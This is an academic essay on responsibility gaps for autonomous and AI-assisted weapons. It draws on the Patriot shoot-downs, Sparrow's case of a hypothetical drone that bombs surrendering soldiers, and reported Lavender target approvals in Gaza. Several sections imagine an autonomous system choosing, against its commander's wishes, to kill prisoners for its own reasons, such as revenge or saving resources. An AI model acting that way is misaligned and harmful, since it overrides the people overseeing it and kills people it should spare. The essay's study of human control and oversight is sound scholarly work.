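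The tracing condition deals with this by not requiring anyone to own the whole mechanism, as long as someone understands what it does and knows that she may have to answer for it. As worded, though, the condition may require too little. Imagine that the engineer who designed the classification software has retired. She knows exactly how it fails, and she knows that people would be right to blame her. She belongs to the system's design history, so she satisfies the condition, although she can no longer change the software or stop a launch. The condition is clearly meant to pick out someone who can take active steps to prevent harm, so it would be better to require explicitly that the person who understands the system also has the power to do so.

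One also has to decide what the mechanism includes. After the war the Army revised Patriot's software to address the faults the war had exposed, and it expanded a test of the new version to try out changes in command arrangements. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, and that the operators' training was inadequate. The Army had replaced the mechanism if it was only the software, but if it also included the crews' habits and training, much of it remained, which would explain why it kept failing in similar ways.

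### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Tracing leads back to an earlier choice, and the person who made it may have had no idea what would come of it. Manuel Vargas raised this objection in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), long before anyone applied tracing to weapons. In his best-known example, a middle manager called Jeff fires some employees cruelly and thoughtlessly. This behaviour comes naturally to him because, as an unpopular teenager, he deliberately made himself into a jerk after noticing that jerks did better with girls. Jeff seems to be to blame for how he treats his staff, and his blame seems to trace back to the teenager's decision. But a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen that his plan would lead to a brutal round of layoffs. If responsibility by tracing requires that the later result was reasonably foreseeable, Jeff seems not to be responsible. Vargas thinks many ordinary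 cases are like this, because people form their habits and characters long before they know what will depend on them.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that this demands too much foresight. The young Jeff could have foreseen that if he became a jerk he would at some point treat some people badly because of it, even though he could not have foreseen that he would fire these employees at this company. They hold that foreseeing the result in these broader terms is enough.

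The Patriot case shows how strong Vargas's objection can be. Designers originally intended the system for use against ordinary aircraft. Hawley describes how engineers added automation over twenty-five years to meet new threats, and crews gradually went from operating the system by hand to supervising it. It is hard to point to one decision at which someone should have foreseen a Tornado descending into Kuwait with a dead transponder. The danger came from the combination of many people's small, reasonable choices.

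Fischer and Tognazzini's reply partly resolves this problem. Nobody could have foreseen that particular aircraft, but someone who knew the test results and how often IFF failed could have foreseen that Patriot would eventually attack a friendly one. However, almost anything is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Anyone who builds a missile can foresee that it may one day kill the wrong person, and that cannot make every engineer responsible for every such death. A sensible limit is that the description must be specific enough to give the person a reason to act differently. Knowing that the software may classify a friendly aircraft as a missile if its transponder is silent is a reason to tighten the criteria, improve training and protect routes home, whereas knowing that missiles sometimes kill the wrong people is not a reason to do anything in particular, except perhaps not to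 build any. Reviewers asked for these specific changes, among others, after the shoot-downs had killed three men.

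## An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers: can the commander who launched it be responsible?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagines a deliberate attack on surrendering soldiers. The two Patriot shoot-downs, by contrast, were mistakes. In Sparrow's example, an uncrewed aircraft flown by software that chooses its targets bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there is no targeting error or confusion about the orders, and that the machine has full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. The machine also has reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want to frighten other enemy soldiers who are watching, or to avenge robots that the enemy has destroyed. None of these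 reasons would justify the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

At the time, the US Army was planning what the media called a "robot army", and the programme's manager assured Sparrow that a person would approve every use of lethal force. Sparrow did not expect such promises to last, because air combat was becoming too fast for people to keep up, an enemy could attack the radio links between operator and weapon, and a country that insisted on human approval would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

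Nothing like Sparrow's aircraft is known to exist. The closest real report is from Libya. According to Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a UN panel of experts found that a Kargu-2 drone there may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. But retreating soldiers, unlike surrendering ones, are still lawful targets, and a drone that classifies objects in camera images does not take into account the burden of guarding prisoners.

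### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the bombing. His argument that nobody could fairly do so, and that such weapons are therefore unethical, has six steps:

1. A war is just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. At some point it becomes unfair to hold them responsible.
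3. A commander's orders influence an autonomous weapon but do not determine what it does. At some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. People can hold a machine responsible only if they could punish it, and they cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So when a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, people cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

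Sparrow defends the opening premise partly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", he writes, and their grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who committed them. The premise allows that some accidental deaths in war have no culprit, and rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for their victims. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

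Peter Königs agrees that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but sees no need to regard them as a problem. Sparrow's point about relatives is the best answer to him, although a government could explain a death and pay compensation for it without blaming anybody.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible, except when they designed the aircraft negligently. They may have warned the army that it sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it may do things that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

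Armies that want autonomous weapons prefer to blame the commander, and Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are different because they choose their targets. Manufacturers advertise smart weapons as more reliable than shells, so autonomy can't just mean missing more often. If a machine really chooses its targets, the officer is answering for the machine's choice.

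Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. Sending a child to kill a particular enemy might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child could still do something else. Children are autonomous enough that the officers who send them into battle don't control what they do, but too young to be responsible for it. He expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

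Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would count as punishment, he says, only if the machine suffered in a way that moved people. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had done it a serious wrong. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

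Much of this depends on Sparrow's claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false of people. An officer who puts a unit with a record of murdering prisoners in charge of a prison camp shares the blame for the next murder, even though the guards are autonomous adults. Under international criminal law, courts can likewise convict commanders who should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. One person's responsibility need not reduce another's.

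So the aircraft's autonomy doesn't by itself excuse the officer who launched it. But the officer in charge of the camp is to blame for a staffing decision, and the guards are still to blame for the murders. Sparrow's case has no equivalent of the guards, so even if the commander was reckless, the soldiers' relatives could blame the commander for sending the aircraft but nobody for choosing to kill men who had surrendered.

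### Machines that learn

Three years before Sparrow, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap", with an argument that applies even to machines that do not take revenge. The maker of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave under specified conditions and can tell the operator. If it misbehaves under those conditions, the maker is at fault, and an operator who ignores the instructions is at fault for what follows. Blaming them is fair because both could have known and done better. Matthias argued that this breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use, because its behaviour then depends on experience that neither of them has seen.

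Suppose Sparrow's aircraft keeps learning after the air force buys it. On several missions, people waving white cloth turn out to be bait for an ambush, and the software comes to treat white cloth as a sign of danger. Later it bombs a column of soldiers carrying white flags. No programmer wrote this rule, and the officer who launched the aircraft could not have found it in a manual. In the Patriot case, by contrast, engineers had written the criteria and could check them.

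Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines or stop expecting people to be responsible for what the machines do. This choice is too stark, because engineers can train a system, stop the learning, and test it before anyone uses it, then repeat the tests after every update. The tested system will still contain rules that nobody wrote, but it will be the same system that flies. Matthias's argument is strongest against weapons that change between the last test and the attack.

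### Himmelreich's commander

Johannes Himmelreich accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but he argues that the commander has that control.

Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he takes the idea from Nozick's conditions for knowledge, but he replaces the belief and the fact with an order and an outcome. A commander controls an outcome if:

1. were she to give the order, the outcome would occur;
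2. were she not to give the order, the outcome would not occur.

If O stands for "she gives the order" and X for the outcome, these conditionals are O □→ X and ¬O □→ ¬X. On the usual reading, O □→ X is true if, among the situations where O holds, X holds in those most like the actual one. Because the actual situation is most like itself, O □→ X is true whenever a commander gives an order and an outcome follows, even if the outcome was a fluke. An officer who orders a private to roll a die would therefore count as controlling the six that came up. To avoid this, Himmelreich requires that the outcome follow the order in all relevantly similar situations, which he calls robust tracking control. On this account the officer does not control the six, because in most similar situations the private rolls something else.

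Himmelreich applies this to commanders who have a real choice, at least between launching a weapon and keeping it on the ground, where only launching it risks harm. If such a commander keeps the aircraft on the ground, it kills nobody. He concludes that she controls whether it inflicts harm, and that the argument for a responsibility gap fails because it assumes she does not.

The commander may not control whom the aircraft harms, but that doesn't excuse her if she controls whether it harms anyone. Himmelreich supports this with a case he calls Random Killing, in which a killer's method leaves it to chance which of two people dies. The killer is responsible for the death that results, even if he hoped the other person would die.

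Another objection is that the commander is responsible only indirectly, through her decision to launch, and not for the bombing itself. Himmelreich replies that on theories that trace responsibility back to earlier choices, all responsibility is indirect, so the objection has little to do with autonomous weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons. Himmelreich's definition puts no condition on the content of the order, or on how that content relates to the outcome, so a commander can control a weapon that does something very unlike what she told it to do. If she had every reason to spare prisoners and the aircraft killed them anyway, it was out of control on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, but on Himmelreich's she may have controlled what it did. The two accounts also draw on different parts of Fischer and Ravizza's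 theory. Himmelreich models his on regulative control, which requires that the agent could have brought about something else, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from guidance control, which does not.

This difference matters if another officer would have launched the aircraft had she refused. The soldiers would then have died whatever she did, so the second condition isn't met. Himmelreich sets such cases aside. His definition gives only a sufficient condition for control, so she may have had control without meeting it, but the definition can't show that she did. Guidance control handles this case easily because it depends on how she actually came to give the order.

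The more serious difficulty is with the first condition. In Random Killing somebody always dies, but suppose Sparrow's aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers on one mission in a thousand. The order to launch it then leads to no war crime in 999 of a thousand similar situations, so the commander does not have robust control over whether a war crime happens. Her order always creates a risk of one. One could instead count as relevantly similar only situations in which the same column surrenders in the same place to an aircraft with the same software in the same state. The bombing might then follow every time, but the commander knew none of those details when she gave the order. The verdict depends on what counts as relevantly similar, which Himmelreich deliberately leaves open. Fischer and Ravizza's verdicts likewise depend on what counts as the same mechanism, which they did not say.

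Even so, the commander's control over the risk matters. She decides whether to expose people to it, and that decision can be reckless. This may be enough to blame her, but she would be blamed for imposing the risk, and she would be just as blameworthy for the 999 missions on which nothing happened.

### How close to the attack must the decision be?

Himmelreich's commander exercises her control once, at launch. Whether that can be enough is what divides Peter Asaro from Mark Roorda.

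Asaro holds that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged, in each case, that it is morally and legally legitimate. He argues that the law implies this duty. The rules that require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, presuppose human judgement, and the rights to life and due process forbid handing that judgement to an automatic process. On his view, the person must therefore decide close to the attack, knowing its circumstances.

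Roorda examines how armies choose targets in practice. NATO's procedure has six phases: the commander sets objectives, staff select targets, staff work out which weapons would suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results. People make most of the important decisions long before a weapon is released, and they apply the law throughout. An autonomous weapon would be one of the options staff consider in the third phase. If they could not be confident that it would act lawfully in the place and period in question, the procedure would require them to choose something else.

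Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied to Roorda that a procedure cannot guarantee that commanders understand the weapon. A surrender after the attack is approved adds a problem of timing. Suppose a commander approves an attack on an armoured column at one o'clock, after her staff have done everything the procedure requires. The column surrenders at half past one, and the aircraft bombs it at two. The soldiers were lawful targets when she approved the attack but not when the bombs fell. However careful she was, she couldn't have taken account of a surrender that had not happened yet.

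The law partly provides for this. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and it requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. But this rule works only if someone can notice the surrender, as the pilot of a crewed aircraft can. If nobody is watching or can call the aircraft back, only its software can recognise the surrender and stop the attack. So Roorda's procedure is sufficient only if the weapon can recognise surrender, or if commanders use it only against targets such as unmanned radar stations, where no one is likely to surrender to it. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this is a requirement that the weapon track the facts after people have stopped making decisions.

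Asaro's rule would deal with the case if the operator looked at the column before approving the attack and had time to think about it. But the rule also excludes many things armies already do. Wood (2026), defending Roorda's side of the argument in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, points out that requiring direct human control over each individual attack would outlaw anti-missile defences, which often work without anyone in or on the loop. It would also cast doubt on long-range artillery and on weapons that scatter several warheads over an area. In the law of war, "attack" can mean a larger operation, not only a single strike. Missile defences are a weaker example than Wood suggests, because their targets are not people who might surrender.

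Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, takes a position between the two. He would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop, but thinks some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. This seems about right for the column. The supervisor need not have approved the attack at two o'clock, but she must have been able to see the white flags and stop it. If she had only a few seconds to intervene, as the Patriot crews did by some accounts, being on the loop would give her little control.

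### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene after launch. In his view, control depends on whether the user has worked out in advance what she wants and uses the weapon to bring it about. He calls systems used this way "will-extending". People defer to "will-offloading" systems instead of making the judgement themselves. His main example of will-offloading is software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

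Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the firing loop, in which a weapon carries out rules, and the policy loop, in which people set them. A commander can be in the policy loop without being in the firing loop. She can choose a weapon with a short range or a small warhead, set it to switch itself off after an hour, confine it to one area, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings that it must never attack. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, she can use it far from building sites, or at night when nobody is working. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood says she was in control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemies is in control even if a civilian turns out to be inside.

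Wood uses this to attack the tracking condition. A thermostat set to 72°F extends the will of the person who set it, but it does not respond to her moral reasons. It won't turn up the heating when a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. Wood concludes that she controls the thermostat and simply forgot to adjust it. He adds that the law does not require weapons to track reasons.

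Wood is partly right, but his argument shows less than he thinks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole mechanism, including the person. If she can turn the dial when she remembers her colleague's illness, the mechanism responds to his needs. Wood then supposes that she can change the setting only early in the morning. If she learns about the visit at noon, the room will be cold whatever she wants. It seems odd to insist that she still controls the temperature, although she did at nine. Wood would say that she controls the tool and that nobody ever fully controls outcomes. But the people in the column care about the outcome, and the thermostat at noon is like the aircraft at half past one.

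How Wood's distinction applies to the column depends on what the commander did. Suppose she sends the aircraft to destroy every armoured vehicle in a valley, knowing that it cannot recognise a white flag. The bombing then follows from her settings, and the aircraft extends her will. On Wood's account, she has control, uses it badly and is responsible for what happens. Now suppose she tells the aircraft only to defeat the enemy in the valley and leaves it to work out how. She hasn't decided what should count as a target, so it is hard to see how the aircraft could be extending her decision. This looks much more like offloading, even though she gave the order herself and no machine recommended anything.

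Sparrow's own version fits neither description well. An aircraft that kills prisoners out of revenge isn't carrying out the commander's will, and she need not have deferred to it, since she may have forbidden exactly this. Wood would reject the case because he holds that machines execute processes and never decide anything. He also assumes that the weapon does not learn in the field. Both assumptions are reasonable for existing weapons. But Wood is then denying that an aircraft like Sparrow's is possible, at least for now, without showing that the commander would be responsible for one.

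### Is responsibility the right thing to worry about?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. On their view, harm is blameless if everyone took proper care, as when a patient dies after competent surgery. If someone did not, the blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

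In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an autonomous machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. They explain it as a difference between the causal control that an artificial agent exercises and the moral control that it should possess or at least emulate. Sparrow's aircraft exercises a great deal of causal control, since it finds the column, aims and releases the bombs. But it doesn't treat surrender as a reason to hold fire, as a decent pilot would. This gap exists from the day the aircraft enters service, even if no enemy ever surrenders to it, so a regulator could identify it before anyone dies, whereas the search for someone to blame begins only after a death.

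The idea of a control gap also clears up a confusion in Sparrow's case. Most people would think the main problem with a machine that deliberately commits this war crime is that it kills soldiers who have surrendered, but Sparrow concludes that the problem is that nobody can stand trial. Using the aircraft would be no more acceptable if a general volunteered to go to prison whenever it did this.

But the idea leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers less often than human pilots do. One could argue that this makes it acceptable, or that no rate of deliberately killing prisoners is acceptable for a machine that could have been built differently. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) takes up Michael Walzer's problem of dirty hands, in which someone does wrong to prevent a greater evil and remains responsible for the wrong.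 Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise, tightly constrained AI system in favour of a less discriminating human process may also have dirty hands. This bears on the last step of Sparrow's argument, because a weapon that leaves nobody to blame might still kill fewer people who should not die.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), criticise what they call deflationism, the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. They also criticise fatalists, who treat it as new and insoluble, and solutionists, who expect a single technical or legal fix. In their view the term covers four different problems:

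- A culpability gap, when nobody meets the conditions for blame, such as intention, knowledge and control. This is the gap that Sparrow and Matthias describe.
- A moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot understand or explain why the system acted as it did. The commander may be unable to tell the soldiers' relatives anything except that the aircraft chose to bomb them.
- A public accountability gap, when officials cannot give the public an adequate account of what was done in its name. A minister questioned about the bombing might have nothing to offer except the manufacturer's assurances.
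- An active responsibility gap, when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duties to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to carry them out. The Patriot developers who left misclassification for the operators to deal with are an example.

The list shows why naming a culprit is not enough. A government could close the culpability gap on paper by making the commander liable for whatever the aircraft does, but its officers would still be unable to explain the bombing or prevent the next one. This might even make matters worse if the designers decided that responsibility was now somebody else's job. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument addresses only the culpability gap. One can accept that nobody ever wrongly escapes blame and still think that the soldiers' relatives deserve an explanation.

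*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This division makes sense for the bombed column, because it can be hard to find out whether anyone was careless, and the aircraft would be dangerous even if everyone knew.

### If nobody could have foreseen the attack

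By Fischer and Tognazzini's standard, a commander who knows that her aircraft cannot recognise a white flag foresees enough to be responsible if she launches it where soldiers are likely to surrender. Oimann calls a case hard when no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The bombing would be a hard case if the engineers had tested the aircraft thoroughly, it had spared surrendering soldiers in every test, the commander knew this and respected its limits, and the aircraft then bombed the soldiers for reasons nobody could have discovered beforehand.

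Sparrow accepts that an officer remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, so his argument about the commander needs the further claim that the machine made a choice. If that claim fails, as Wood thinks it does, Sparrow has no argument left against blaming an officer who knew the risk. In the hard case, though, the commander has an excuse whether or not the machine chose anything, because she had good reason to think it would not bomb surrendering soldiers. An officer whose thoroughly tested artillery shell went wrong would have the same excuse. She is still not to blame, but for a reason that isn't specific to autonomous weapons.

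Matthias's argument does rely on what people could have known, and it holds up better, within limits. If engineers release a weapon that will go on learning in ways they can't predict, they know that they can't predict it. Someone who knowingly sends out such a weapon takes an obvious risk, even if she could never have guessed the particular rule about white cloth. A responsibility gap arises only when people had good evidence that they understood the machine but were mistaken, which is probably rarer than Matthias suggested.

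Himmelreich's argument survives, but it shows at most that the commander can't plead lack of control. His conditions concern what would happen if she gave or withheld the order, not what she knew, and he expressly sets aside the question of knowledge. So he can say that she controlled whether the aircraft did harm even in the hard case. But in that case, like the nurse with the mislabelled vial, she lacks the knowledge that responsibility also requires.

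Wood's account fares worse because two of his claims about unpredictable weapons are in tension. He says that a system is under meaningful human control as long as its user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He also says that people who use unpredictable systems still control them, though using them may violate the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. If reasonable foresight is necessary for control, the commander in the hard case had no meaningful control, although she was as careful as anyone could be. If it isn't, control no longer guarantees the clear line of responsibility he wants it to provide. The better reading is that foresight is necessary, since the competence he demands of users would otherwise be pointless. On that reading, the aircraft was not extending her will when it bombed the column, although everyone had reason to think it was.

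The idea of a control gap is the least affected, because a machine can be too dangerous even if no one could have known it. The aircraft exposed surrendering soldiers to too much risk and should not have been flying. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would presumably say that no one is to blame for the deaths, and in the hard case this seems correct. But the deaths were not just bad luck, like deaths from lightning, because someone decided to use a weapon that might kill. The state that used it owes the families an explanation and compensation.

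The excuse also stops working once one aircraft has bombed a surrendering column. The possibility is then foreseeable, and anyone who launches another aircraft with the same software takes a known risk. But the next commander will actually know of that risk only if someone investigates the first attack and tells her what they found, and the Patriot crews' training showed that this can't be taken for granted.

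## Target lists in Gaza: a person approves what a machine proposes

With a decision-support system, software proposes targets or actions and a person has to approve them, whereas nobody approved the attack by Sparrow's aircraft. This seems to meet Asaro's demand for a human judgement in each case and close to the attack. Whether it does depends on what the person does before approving, and the best-known evidence on that comes from the war in Gaza.

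Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported on such approvals for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI systems that generate targets.

### What the officers alleged

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, and only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence about each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as this kind of target, which meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence had never followed.

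According to the officers, the army began using a program called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Being in a chat group with a militant or often changing phones might raise a score. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, and one of them, a senior officer called B., said the number depended on the threshold.

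About two weeks into the war, by this account, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

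The officers' accounts differ on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of them, E., said it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. But the army reportedly started relying on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that only some weeks later did the list of people to track grow to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army used the lists this way for a much shorter time than the rest of the testimony implies.

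### The army's denial and the evidence since

The army rejected the central claims in a statement to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the army did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

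Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence against the first denial. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool learned from the records of people the army already suspected and then looked for similar people in the general population. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The army's denial covered any AI system of this kind, so the presentation is evidence against it even if the journalists had asked about a different tool.

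The claims about what analysts did are harder to check. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when or where the army used its tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge such claims unless the army opened its systems to outsiders.

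The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the army's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) describes interviews with 24 soldiers and intelligence personnel, whose faces and voices the filmmakers disguised. On 1 October, the army denied that it had let AI select targets or approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*).

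The 24 witnesses corroborate one another less than their number suggests because, as The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out, they talk about different things, from AI to the burning of houses. The article also notes that the filmmakers did not ask the army to respond before the film came out. In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham answers that the Guardian, which produced the film, had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed. The 20 seconds, the 90 percent and the permitted number of deaths remain allegations by insiders whom outsiders cannot question, and the army denies the most important of them.

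### What the reported figures imply

If the officers' figures are right, 10 percent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not militants, which means it wrongly marked 3,700 people. The error rate comes from a sample of several hundred, and if the sample had 300 people, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. The rate also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample, and B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. Lowering it would have added people who resembled known militants less closely, so the share of mistakes probably rose.

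On the same figures, Lavender would have been wrong about one marked person in ten, which is the rate that matters to an officer reviewing its list. The program can look much more accurate when the 3,700 mistakes are compared with Gaza's population of about 2.3 million, because it would have wrongly marked only about one non-militant in 600.

Reviewing each of 37,000 people for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. Reviewing each for an hour would have taken 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour days. That is slow for an army that wants targets at once, but it is possible.

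None of this shows how many people died. Lavender marked people whom the army never attacked, and a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths isn't an average. The Times of Israel reported that Israeli military officials have estimated two or three civilian deaths for every militant killed, but that estimate covers every kind of attack in the war.

### Two officers who approve the same strike

Suppose B. described his work accurately. He was in the loop, since approval depended on his check, and he was a normal adult who could tell a militant from a civilian. But on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, his responsibility depends on whether the process that led to his approval would have responded to other reasons.

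Suppose the marked man is a civilian who was given his militant cousin's old phone. B. said that mistakes about phones like this were the most common. The officer hears a male voice and approves the target. He would also approve if the man worked for the civil defence service, but would reject the target if the voice were a woman's. The process therefore reacts to hardly any reason but one, much like Matilda, who would stop waltzing for exactly $1,000. That meets Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity requirement, but falls well short of the regular pattern of recognition that they also require.

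The procedure gave the officer no way to find out that the man was a civilian, and nobody was going to tell him. If the mechanism is whatever produced the strike, it has to include the procedure that determined which facts reached him. So even if his own judgement responded to reasons, in that he would have refused the strike had he been told, this isn't enough to show that the whole mechanism did.

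An officer might instead read the intelligence on a marked man, look for reports from other sources, and approve the target because an informer has lied to her. The man is a civilian and dies, as in the first case. But she would have refused if the evidence had pointed the other way. Her mechanism responds to reasons, but she lacks knowledge, like the nurse with the mislabelled vial. Responsibility for the death may trace to the informer, or to someone who vouched for him without good grounds. B. could not offer the same excuse, because by his own account he knew that about one target in ten was wrong and that his check would not catch men who had been wrongly marked.

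The table compares two officers given the same list of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are civilians, 20 of them women. The first officer rejects only the women. The second recognises three quarters of the civilians and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the militants. The army's records might look much the same for both officers.

| Invented example | Approved | Civilians among those approved |
|---|---|---|
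| Officer who checks only that the target is a man | 980 of 1,000 | 80 (8.2%) |
| Officer who checks the evidence | 907 of 1,000 | 25 (2.8%) |

Both officers approve more than 90 percent of the list, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that an officer approves names without examining them. A more informative test would be to add known civilians to the list and count how many the officer rejects. An army could do this without telling its officers which names were tests, and it would learn more about its control from the results than from a rule requiring independent examination.

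B. said that permission to bomb also depended on an assessment of the expected civilian harm, so approving a name was only part of the decision. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece, accuses Abraham of treating intelligence assessments as if they were final decisions to strike. It also reports the Guardian's reply that the film's witnesses included people involved in final authorisation. The criticism is partly fair, since a careful commander at a later stage could make the whole process responsive to reasons again. But if she only counts the neighbours and takes the man's identity as settled, nobody in the chain has checked who he is.

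### Experiments on deference to machines

B. described a rule that limited how much officers checked. Even officers who are free to check properly may defer to a machine more than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, depending on their group. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. If this carries over to armies, a short briefing that mentions a 90 percent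 success rate might be close to the worst way to prepare an approving officer.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested the decision itself more directly. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian, and then saw one of the images again without its symbol. They classified it, heard a robot's opinion, classified it again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers warned them that the robot could be wrong, but in fact its opinions were random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement more than half of the time in a first experiment, with over 100 people, and about two thirds of the time in a second, with over 400. Their accuracy fell substantially. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone would be right 50 percent of the time if they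 always followed random advice.

Neither study tested soldiers at work. Surveys of US officers, such as those by Paul Lushenko, mostly measure attitudes to AI, not how officers respond when a system is wrong. The closest thing to a test of professionals is an older simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998), in which airline pilots received a false engine fire message that other instruments contradicted. All the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. This is worrying for any system of approval, because an officer may sincerely report having checked a target when she did not.

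Laboratory tasks can show that a tendency exists, but not how strong it is in war. Holbrook's participants had seen each image only for a moment, so it was reasonable to take a second opinion seriously. An analyst with a file of intercepted calls has much better grounds for disagreeing. Laboratory participants might also be more careless than soldiers, because their wrong answers kill nobody. But they have no superiors shouting at them to find more targets, as B. said his did, and they have not just lost friends in an attack.

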